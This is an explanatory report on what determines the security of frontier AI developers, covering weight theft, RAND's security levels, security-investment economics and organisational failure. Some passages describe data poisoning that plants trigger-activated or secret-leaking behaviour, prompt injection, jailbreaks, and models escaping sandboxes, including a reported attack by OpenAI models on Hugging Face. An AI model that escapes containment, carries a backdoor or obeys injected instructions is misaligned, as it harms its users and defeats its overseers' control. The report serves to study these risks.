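# What determines the security of AI developers and the systems they deploy

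## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Security at an AI developer means protecting its models, and the secrets and systems behind them, from people who would steal, alter or misuse them. Frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest current capability and have the most at stake. They have very large budgets, but specialists disagree over how much security the money buys. Knowing what such a company holds at each stage of a model's life, and who might attack it, makes that disagreement easier to follow.

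### From training to customers

An AI model is a program containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, clusters of specialised chips process huge collections of text and other data and adjust those numbers until the program's output is good. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the original company's filters and monitoring, and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Besides the weights and computers, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which is how the numbers are arranged, and might be able to work that out from the weights.

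The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up on a monitored network. Few employees need to read the weights file. Most only need to send the model questions and get answers, which a developer can allow through a narrow interface that never exposes the weights.

Research secrets, the methods a company has found for getting more out of the same chips and data, are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, is devoted to them. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A research secret may be in source code, a design document, a chat channel and the memories of a dozen people at once, and some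 are short enough to state in a sentence. Participants in the workshop behind the report thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it can benefit only by selling it to someone who has them.

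Besides theft, developers have to guard against tampering during training. In data poisoning, an attacker slips chosen material into the training data, which may produce a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a variant in which the model leaks its developer's secrets once it is in use. Attackers can also get in through the open-source software that AI companies build on, because a corrupted component reaches everyone who installs it.

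Before releasing a model, staff work on it in the research environment, the internal computers where they train it, refine its behaviour, run it on programming tasks and try to provoke dangerous answers. Much of the risk at this stage comes from the number of people and programs that need access to the model. Security staff try to give each person, program or model only the access its task requires, a rule called least privilege. They also try to reduce standing access, which is permission that stays on even when nobody needs it. Employees' AI tools make this harder, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a secret to an employee who is not cleared to see it.

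In 2026 it also became urgent at this stage to contain the developer's own models. A model under training or test often has to write and run code, and one that is good at hacking may find a way off the machine where it is supposed to stay. That July, models belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). A month later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules for the company's research computers. Work that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems. So does software that could be corrupted by model output it processes. OpenAI also reduced standing access and redesigned its networks to try to ensure that no single failure would open a path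 to the internet. Much of this is familiar security engineering, but the designers now have to assume that the intruder starts inside the system, where the company itself put it.

Customers use the model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the software, filters and permissions through which they reach it. Deployment exposes more to attackers. Customers' conversations and files may sit on the company's servers or with its vendors, the outside companies that supply it with software, labour, testing or computing. Anyone with an account can now try to get past the safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and training meant to stop misuse. Some will look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. Other attackers may target the customer by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. This is called prompt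 injection, and a model that follows the hidden instructions acts against its own user.

A rival can even take much of a strong model's ability without touching the file, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The technical point holds even though Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and so speaks for companies with a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

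Meserole's testimony also covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. He divides such a system into the model, the "harness" of software around it, the computing environment where it runs and the outside tools it can call. Engineers find it hard to predict how the model and the harness will fail, but they can set firm limits on the environment and the tools, such as blocking a network connection, that contain the damage whatever the model does. The risk is greatest when one agent can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out. For sensitive uses, he suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities, though this makes agents somewhat less useful.

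### RAND's attackers and its five levels

RAND's 2024 study covers only one item from this inventory, the theft of weights, and not tampering, customer data or jailbreaks. It is unusually concrete on that subject, and its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, have become a common yardstick for developers and their critics. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier companies and six national-security specialists from government, and combined their views with published cases.

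They began by sorting attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes before it, and each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 |
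| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion |

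An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. States, which make up the upper two classes, have more resources than the other attackers and also different abilities. A state can intercept communications, give its agents legal cover, and reuse tools from earlier operations, so its next break-in may cost far less than developing the attack from scratch.

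RAND then catalogued 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Some methods are mundane, such as exploiting a software flaw that the company has not yet fixed, although a fix exists, or finding a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights. Others involve people, such as bribing an employee or getting a spy hired. Some of the most expensive attacks use a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Cheap attacks can also be dangerous. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

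The experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the first three classes and higher for one or both of the state classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. RAND used the scores to build the levels. A defence against a method is first required at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The researchers adjusted the levels over several rounds with the experts.

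SL1 means using modern cloud services and standard products sensibly. SL2 means applying well-known security measures everywhere, including strong passwords, hardware login keys, encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, and a security team that is always on call. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, the defender has to assume that someone hostile already has access, and so must shrink the attack surface, the sum of all the points at which an attacker could try to get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Fewer people are allowed to access the weights, those who do must use restricted software, and the company has two independent layers of defence in case one fails. Even this level is demanding for the leading companies. According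 to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported assessments in December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

At SL4, developers no longer trust ordinary software and hardware at the critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave where the weights are stored, and special processors protect the weights even while the model is running. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of defence and a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. SL5 calls for eight layers and for keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where a model is serving users. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.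 In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and expected that developers would need help from the national-security community to reach it.

These security levels are informed judgement, and nobody has tested them against a record of which companies had their weights stolen. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but split on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Across all the levels, they agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which matter most.

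Two further cautions apply to a company's security level. First, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so an excellent firewall does not help against a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy. Second, RAND defined its attacker classes by headcount before AI agents could do much hacking. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents throughout their attacks, and that fairly unskilled criminals have developed and sold ransomware written with AI. If AI supplies part of the skill, a small group may be as capable as one from a higher class, and a defence built for the lower class will protect less than its level suggests.

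Many security failures happen without such help. In the 2026 study of research secrets, the experts rated several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, and the sensitive information former employees still know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of these methods mainly to human and procedural failures by the defender.

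### Why a count of breaches is a poor measure

The obvious way to compare companies is to count how often attackers get in. The trouble is that a breach enters the count only if someone tries, succeeds, gets noticed and the company then tells. Roughly,

known breaches = attempts × chance of success × chance of detection × chance of disclosure.

Better defences reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but the number of publicly known breaches also depends on how many attacks a company faces and how many break-ins it notices and discloses. Suppose two companies each face 100 serious attempts and disclose every break-in they find. At the first, 10 per cent of attempts succeed and the company notices a fifth of the break-ins, which makes two known breaches. At the second, 5 per cent succeed and the company notices four-fifths of them, which makes four. The second company appears less secure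 because it reports more breaches, although it had half as many break-ins. These numbers are invented, but any firm that improves its monitoring faster than its defences will produce the same effect.

National statistics can also undercount breaches and attacks. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, the survey may systematically understate the true level because organisations can report only what they have detected. The figure also combines attacks with breaches, so it does not measure how often defences fail. Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey* gives the figure for large organisations as 69 per cent. Large firms may be worse protected, but they also have more to steal and more systems to attack,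 and they can afford staff to look for breaches. The percentages alone do not show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

A company with no known incidents may have strong defences or weak monitoring, or no capable attacker may have tried yet. A clean record is least informative about the attackers who matter most to frontier developers. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions by skilled groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

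Staged attacks partly solve this problem. If a company hires skilled outsiders to try to steal its weights, it knows how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, so it can measure the chance of success almost directly. RAND's benchmarks require such tests, which at SL4 include attempts to exfiltrate the weights. But a hired team can imitate a crime syndicate much better than a thousand specialists with a state's legal powers and years to work. For the most capable attackers, the evidence has to come largely from expert judgement and from breaches that investigators have reconstructed.

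People who weigh that evidence tend towards one of three views. The first is that a developer's security depends on its budget, because only a rich company can pay for the specialists, equipment and constant testing that the higher levels require. The second is that security depends on how the developer is organised, because money does not determine who has access, how many copies exist or whether a security team can delay a launch. The third is that no company can resist a determined state on its own, and the leading developers will need intelligence, expertise and binding rules from governments.

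## The case that large budgets make developers secure

The argument for large budgets starts with the fact that much of security costs about the same whatever the company's size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping three analysts at a monitoring desk around the clock takes at least thirteen full-time staff, without allowing for illness or holidays. A start-up with one cluster of chips needs that desk as much as a large company does. Both also need a red team to attack their own systems and find the gaps before others do. Suppose this programme costs $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend a fifth of that on security. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, it takes in $20 million in less than three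 hours.

A rich company can also outbid others for the few people who have experience defending a network against a state's intelligence service. It can replace an old system that a poorer company would continue to patch, and it can keep spare machines so that engineers can take a cluster offline for repairs without stopping a training run.

Frontier developers can also use their own models to look for flaws in their own software. Meserole calls such models "friendly attackers" and points to Google's Big Sleep agent, which had found roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software by the summer of 2025. Models can also sort through security alerts, which are too numerous for human analysts to read. Other defenders share some of this advantage. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now run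 programmes that give selected outside defenders access to models with strong hacking skills. But a developer has its newest model before anyone else, and it owns or rents the computers to run that model over its whole codebase repeatedly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closest to the budget view in Meserole's testimony to Congress. He said that AI-assisted hacking particularly threatens small and under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to pass over many of these targets because they were not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort required. This suggests that ample resources should make an AI developer harder to attack, though the testimony does not compare AI developers or claim that richer ones are safer. Meserole also says that many of the important controls for frontier AI are standard ones, such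 as access controls and continuous monitoring, and a company does not need billions of dollars for those.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard way of working out how much a company should spend on security. Two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company with one set of information to protect. If the company spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. If it spends z, the probability falls to

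S = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β (which is at least 1) describe how well the spending works. Let L be the loss from a breach. In the original paper, L also includes the probability that anyone attacks at all, but here it is simpler to assume that someone certainly will. The company wants to minimise the expected loss plus the security bill:

S·L + z = vL / (αz + 1)^β + z

Another dollar of security is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Spending should stop at the point where the two are equal, which calculus gives as

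αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1

and solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar fails to pay for itself and the company should spend nothing.

Take v = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 1 per $10 million. With these values the first $10 million halves the chance of a breach, from 50 to 25 per cent. The next halving costs $20 million and the one after that $40 million. For a loss of $1 billion, αvL is 50, and its square root is about 7.07. The company should therefore spend 6.07 times $10 million, or about $61 million, which leaves a risk of 0.5/7.07, or 7.1 per cent. Other losses work the same way:

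| Loss from a breach | Spending that pays | Remaining risk | Spending as a share of vL, the expected loss with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $12 million | 22.4% | 25% |
| $1 billion | $61 million | 7.1% | 12% |
| $10 billion | $214 million | 2.2% | 4% |
| $100 billion | $697 million | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The values of v, α and β are invented, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding the real probabilities. Only data on actual companies can show whether spending works this well. But the pattern in the table, which expresses the budget view mathematically, is more general than these values. Companies with more at stake have reason to spend more, and if they do, they end up with a lower risk.

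The last column never exceeds 25 per cent because, when β is 1, the best amount to spend as a share of the expected loss is (√x − 1)/x, where x is αvL. This peaks at one quarter, when x is 4. For other values of β the peak is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is about 30 per cent when β is 2 and rises towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb proved the same 37 per cent ceiling for a second, quite different formula. Baryshnikov showed in 2012 that it holds much more generally, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). The ceiling would make a poor target, because for a $10 billion loss in the example, a company that spent 37 per cent of the expected loss would spend more than eight times the best amount.

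Gordon and Loeb's second formula, S = v^(αz+1), gives weaker support for large budgets. Security spending raises v to a higher power, which hardly helps if v is already close to 1. Squaring 0.95, for example, only lowers it to 0.90. In one of the paper's examples, spending pays only for information whose unprotected risk lies between about 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. Gordon and Loeb mention a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, which can leak in so many ways that watching every employee and contact is not worth the cost. A research secret that a dozen engineers can each state in a sentence seems similar. Protecting model weights, which are huge and which few people need to read, seems a much better use of the money.

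### Scale, and the argument for fewer projects

Gordon and Loeb's main result assumes that the company already has some security in place, so it can add more in small steps. A large upfront cost changes the result for small companies. In the example, a company facing a $100 million loss starts with an expected loss of $50 million. Spending $12 million on security brings the total of expected loss and spending down to $35 million, a saving of $15 million. But if the company first has to pay $20 million for the monitoring desk and the red team, the programme costs more than it saves, and a company that cares only about money will spend nothing and accept a 50 per cent risk. The company with $1 billion at stake saves $369 million before the upfront cost, so it will still pay the $20 million.

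If scale helps this much, one large project might be easier to guard than several smaller ones. Under the formula, two rival developers that each face a $1 billion loss should spend about $61 million each, or $121 million together, which leaves each with a 7.1 per cent risk. If the attacks on them are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is 13.6 per cent. A merged project with $2 billion at stake should spend $90 million, which leaves a 5 per cent risk. People who favour merging also argue that a thief needs only one copy, so a group of rivals is only as secure as its weakest member, and that every extra project adds people who could leak secrets or spy.

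This argument has come up in a debate over whether Western countries should combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The research organisation Forethought (2024) judged in *Should there be just one western AGI project* that the effect of a single project on security is unclear. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, though not necessarily fewer components. It might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. If the extra resources came from the US government, it could offer them to several projects instead.

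Suppose the merged project provokes stronger attackers, so that each dollar of defence in the formula works half as well. The project then has to spend $121 million and still faces a 7.1 per cent risk. Its spending and its expected loss of $141 million are the same as the two separate companies' combined totals. The merger would then help only if one theft did as much damage as two, which may well be true when the thief is a hostile state that needs just one good model.

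Concentrating AGI development in one project makes carelessness and poor security more damaging. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report informed by interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

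Another, more ordinary drawback of scale is that large companies have more to guard. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, to $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025. According to Rijo, the company has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and the security of whatever it keeps there depends partly on Google. A monitoring desk may be a fixed cost for a company of a given size, but a company growing this fast has to keep extending what the desk covers.

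Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, whereas *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. With such an attacker, the spending that is optimal in Gordon and Loeb's model is too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability, and the best amount can be as high as the whole potential loss. The best amount can also jump between "all in" and nothing as the initial vulnerability changes. If real attackers behave like this, a partial defence may be a waste of money, which favours companies that can afford a full one.

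### Harm that falls on other people

So far the developer has counted only its own losses. Suppose that a theft of model weights does $10 billion of harm, of which the developer bears $1 billion and other people, such as the victims of criminals who use the stolen model for hacking, bear the rest. The developer stops spending on security at $61 million, because beyond that point another dollar saves it less than a dollar. If everyone's losses are counted, it should spend $214 million. The extra $153 million would reduce the expected harm by $483 million, from $707 million to $224 million, but the developer itself would save only $48 million of that.

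Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Gordon and his co-authors added externalities to the model in 2015 and found that they raise the socially best investment by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*. In the example, the external loss with no spending is $4.5 billion, so the increase would be limited to about $1.7 billion, far more than the $153 million needed.

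This is a serious problem for the budget view because a larger budget would not fix it. If the developer became ten times richer and its own share of the harm stayed at $1 billion, it would still spend only $61 million on security. The example may even understate the problem. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model because considering only the average outcome is no longer reasonable when so much is at stake. In those cases, a cautious decision-maker would spend more than the amount given by the formula.

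Defenders of the budget view can reply that a frontier developer stands to lose more than $1 billion, because courts may make it pay for harm to others. If it had to cover half of the outside harm in the example, its stake would rise to $5.5 billion and it would spend $156 million on security, leaving a 3 per cent risk. Liability gives a rich company a stronger incentive than a start-up, because the rich company has more to lose before it goes bankrupt. But the victims would first have to show that their attacker used the stolen model and that the developer was at fault, and both are hard to prove when the thief works in secret.

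Reputation may matter more. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in revenue over the previous twelve months, and customers that large can question it closely after a breach. At the third quarter's rate, losing a tenth of its revenue for a year would cost Anthropic nearly $7 billion. If all of that is treated as loss (an overstatement, since its costs would fall too), the formula gives about $174 million, compared with $214 million when everyone's losses are counted. But customers can react only to breaches they hear about, and many intrusions by states never become public.

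The weights are also valuable to the company itself. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original, so theft would hurt the company mainly through competition. Ordinary competition is already expensive. Price cuts with new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A criminal group selling cheap access to a stolen model could add to that pressure. An intelligence agency that quietly used the model for its own hacking would not take away any customers, though it might do far more harm to everyone else.

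A company can also bind itself to consider people other than its stockholders. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. After the sale, the founders' company will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so outside investors could not easily vote down an expensive security programme. But the duty to balance interests does not set a level of security spending. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that in the October version of the filing Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

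These replies are strongest when a theft becomes public and the developer loses customers as a result. They are weak when a state steals in secret, because the developer may bear very little of the harm.

### What developers have, and what they disclose

The leading developers can afford the right amount, whatever it is. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September 2026. The $214 million in the example is about 0.15 per cent of that, and just over 1 per cent of the $17.5 billion the company spent on operations in the third quarter. Cutting the risk in the example to one in a thousand would cost about $5 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent that much on computing power under short-term contracts in the same quarter.

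Anthropic also needs the money for other things. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Some of the infrastructure could help with security, since the company is building dedicated data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but Nolan reports that the reason for building them is lower cost.

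OpenAI's finances are less public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of the two companies' accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Those figures come from a financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power. Although OpenAI spent far more than it earned, $214 million would have been well under 1 per cent of its costs.

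It is unclear how much of this money goes to security. Nolan's account of Anthropic's filing gives figures for charitable matching and price cuts but none for security, and the headline figures for OpenAI do not separate it either. Gordon and Loeb noted in 2002 that firms tend to book an inordinate share of their security costs as operating expenses, which hides them in a larger total. Security spending is also hard to separate from other spending at an AI developer. An engineer who rebuilds the training cluster so that fewer people can reach the weights may count as research staff, and the computing time a model uses to look for flaws may appear under computing.

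Gordon and Loeb's formula does not include the company's wealth. Wealth matters when a company cannot afford the optimal investment, z*, or when its size changes what is at stake or how much security each dollar buys. Anthropic can afford z*, and on these figures so could OpenAI in 2025. Spending at companies this rich depends mainly on how large a loss their managers expect to bear, and the headline accounts do not show whether they would spend closer to $61 million or $214 million.

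## The case that organisation matters more than money

The view that organisation matters more than money rests partly on evidence from cash machine fraud. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reported that American banks suffered much less of this fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, although they spent less on security. He attributed the difference to who had to pay for the fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In the other three countries, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless, which led to epidemics of fraud.

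Anderson's general rule is to expect problems wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. The rule applies to a developer and the outsiders a stolen model would harm, and it can also apply to two departments of one company. For example, a research team might want to copy a model to a less protected cluster so that its experiment finishes a week sooner. If the copy leaks, the security department gets the blame. A larger security budget does not change the team's incentive to make the copy.

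Anderson also explained why a sensible company might sell software before it is safe. Where customers find it hard to switch, the first company to win them may keep them for years, so "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can be a rational policy. He distrusted security certificates because of the incentives behind them. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it relied on. Later schemes made the vendor pay, and vendors could shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditors has the same incentive to pick lenient ones.

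The bank comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differed in more than their liability rules. Banks also hear about cash-machine fraud from customers who complain, but an AI developer gets no such complaints when a spy copies a file.

### The arithmetic of many ways in

An attacker needs one way in, while the defender has to think of them all. Suppose a company has 1,000 ways in, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an attacker through in a given year, and suppose they are independent of one another. The chance of a breach is

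1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent.

If the company pays to halve each of those risks, the chance of a breach falls to 1 − 0.9995^1000, or 39 per cent. Now suppose it completely closes 999 of the 1,000 ways in but forgets the last, an old test server with a 20 per cent chance of letting someone in. The chance of a breach is then 20 per cent, and further spending on the other 999 will not reduce it.

Budgets still matter in this example, because the expensive work of dealing with the 999 risks other than the forgotten server cut the chance from 71 per cent to 20 per cent. But dealing with the remaining 20 per cent may take only an accurate list of the company's machines and someone whose job is to maintain it.

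As a company grows, attackers have more ways in. Every new employee has a password and a laptop, and every new vendor needs some connection to the company. The company's own systems also connect to each other, and while 10 systems can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950. If the company in the example doubles to 2,000 ways in, each still carrying a 0.1 per cent risk, the chance of a breach rises to 86 per cent. If it also halves each risk, the chance returns to 63 per cent.

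RAND's SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, but real defences are seldom independent. If an attacker gets past each layer 10 per cent of the time and the layers are independent, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a single password that opens both, both fail about 5 per cent of the time, so the second layer only roughly halves the risk.

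Anderson used a calculation of this kind to argue that a defender's resources make little difference when a program is large. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which is found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so the defender has almost certainly missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take ten times as many hours.) AI models make testing much cheaper, but for attackers as well. Anderson considered ways around this problem, including two that depend on design: using better programming tools to remove a whole class of bugs at once, and keeping the security-critical part of a program small enough to check thoroughly.

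The economist Hal Varian, with whom Anderson worked at Berkeley in 2001 and 2002 according to Anderson's *Security Economics*, studied what happens when several parties share a defence. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares them to people building a city wall. Sometimes their efforts add up, and sometimes the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Each party chooses the effort x that maximises

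P·v − c·x

where P is the chance that the system holds, v is what the party gains if it does, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Varian leaves P general, but for illustration let P = 1 − 1/(1 + x). A party acting alone then stops when 1 + x equals the square root of v/c.

Suppose a developer with a v/c of 100 and a vendor with a v/c of 4 hold the same secret. Alone, the developer would choose an effort of 9, which leaves a 10 per cent risk, and the vendor would choose an effort of 1, which leaves a 50 per cent risk. If their efforts add up, the vendor does nothing and relies on the developer, and the risk is 10 per cent. If the weakest link determines the risk, it is 50 per cent, and the developer gains nothing by trying harder than the vendor. Multiplying the developer's stake by ten cuts the risk to about 3 per cent when efforts add up, but leaves it at 50 per cent in the weakest-link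 case.

Varian also shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because the worst of fifty vendors is likely to be worse than the worst of five. The exception is a group whose members are all alike, where adding members does not reduce reliability. This is a reason to hold every vendor to the same standard. According to Varian, making a vendor pay for any damage is not enough in general, and the law should set a standard of care and hold liable whoever falls below it. A contract that sets security requirements and gives the developer a right to inspect could have much the same effect.

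### How organisations get used to warnings

People may know about a weak point for years without fixing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected to find NASA managers breaking rules, but found that they had consistently followed procedures. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers kept applying fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

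Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less, which convinced engineers that they had solved the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that people took them as a sign the machine was working as expected.

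NASA's organisation made the drift hard to stop. The agency needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress each year. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so their reviews tended to confirm the judgements they were meant to test. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their funding and authority, and could not run independent tests.

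After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. NASA had come to accept another fault, which was that foam fell off during launches. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home.

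A security team that has granted a hundred exceptions without a known breach may take the same false comfort from its record. Its information is worse than that of NASA's engineers, who could inspect the seals after each flight, because a company may never find out who got in through a gap it left open.

### Whether complex systems can be safe

Researchers disagree about how far good management can help. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought that some technologies would have accidents no matter who ran them. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, such accidents result from interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody can predict, and tight coupling, which means that a fault spreads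 before anyone has time to understand and contain it. Backups may make matters worse because they add complexity.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied that some organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations" and attributed their safety to technical skill, constant attention to small failures and a willingness to let the people who know most about a problem decide what to do, even if that means ignoring a foolish rule.

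The safety engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both Perrow's normal accident theory and the research on high-reliability organisations. Perrow's theory implies high accident rates for nuclear weapons and aircraft, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly from its accident record. Air traffic control, a standard example of a high-reliability organisation, is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, controlled the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, considered the high-reliability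 findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

On this account, the danger depends on each system's design. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the most expensive and least effective safety measures, and say that removing a hazard usually costs less. Confidence in *Challenger*'s backup O-ring contributed to the decision to launch, and both the primary and the backup failed. For an AI developer, removing a hazard might mean deleting an unneeded copy of the weights, or dividing a network so that a stolen password opens only one part of it.

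These theories are about accidents, in which faults combine by chance. An intruder searches for a combination of faults that will let them in, so complexity probably does more harm to a company under attack than to a power plant.

### Seven factors to test

These arguments suggest seven features of a company that should affect how often attackers succeed, whatever its budget.

| Factor | What to look for | What the organisational view predicts |
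|---|---|---|
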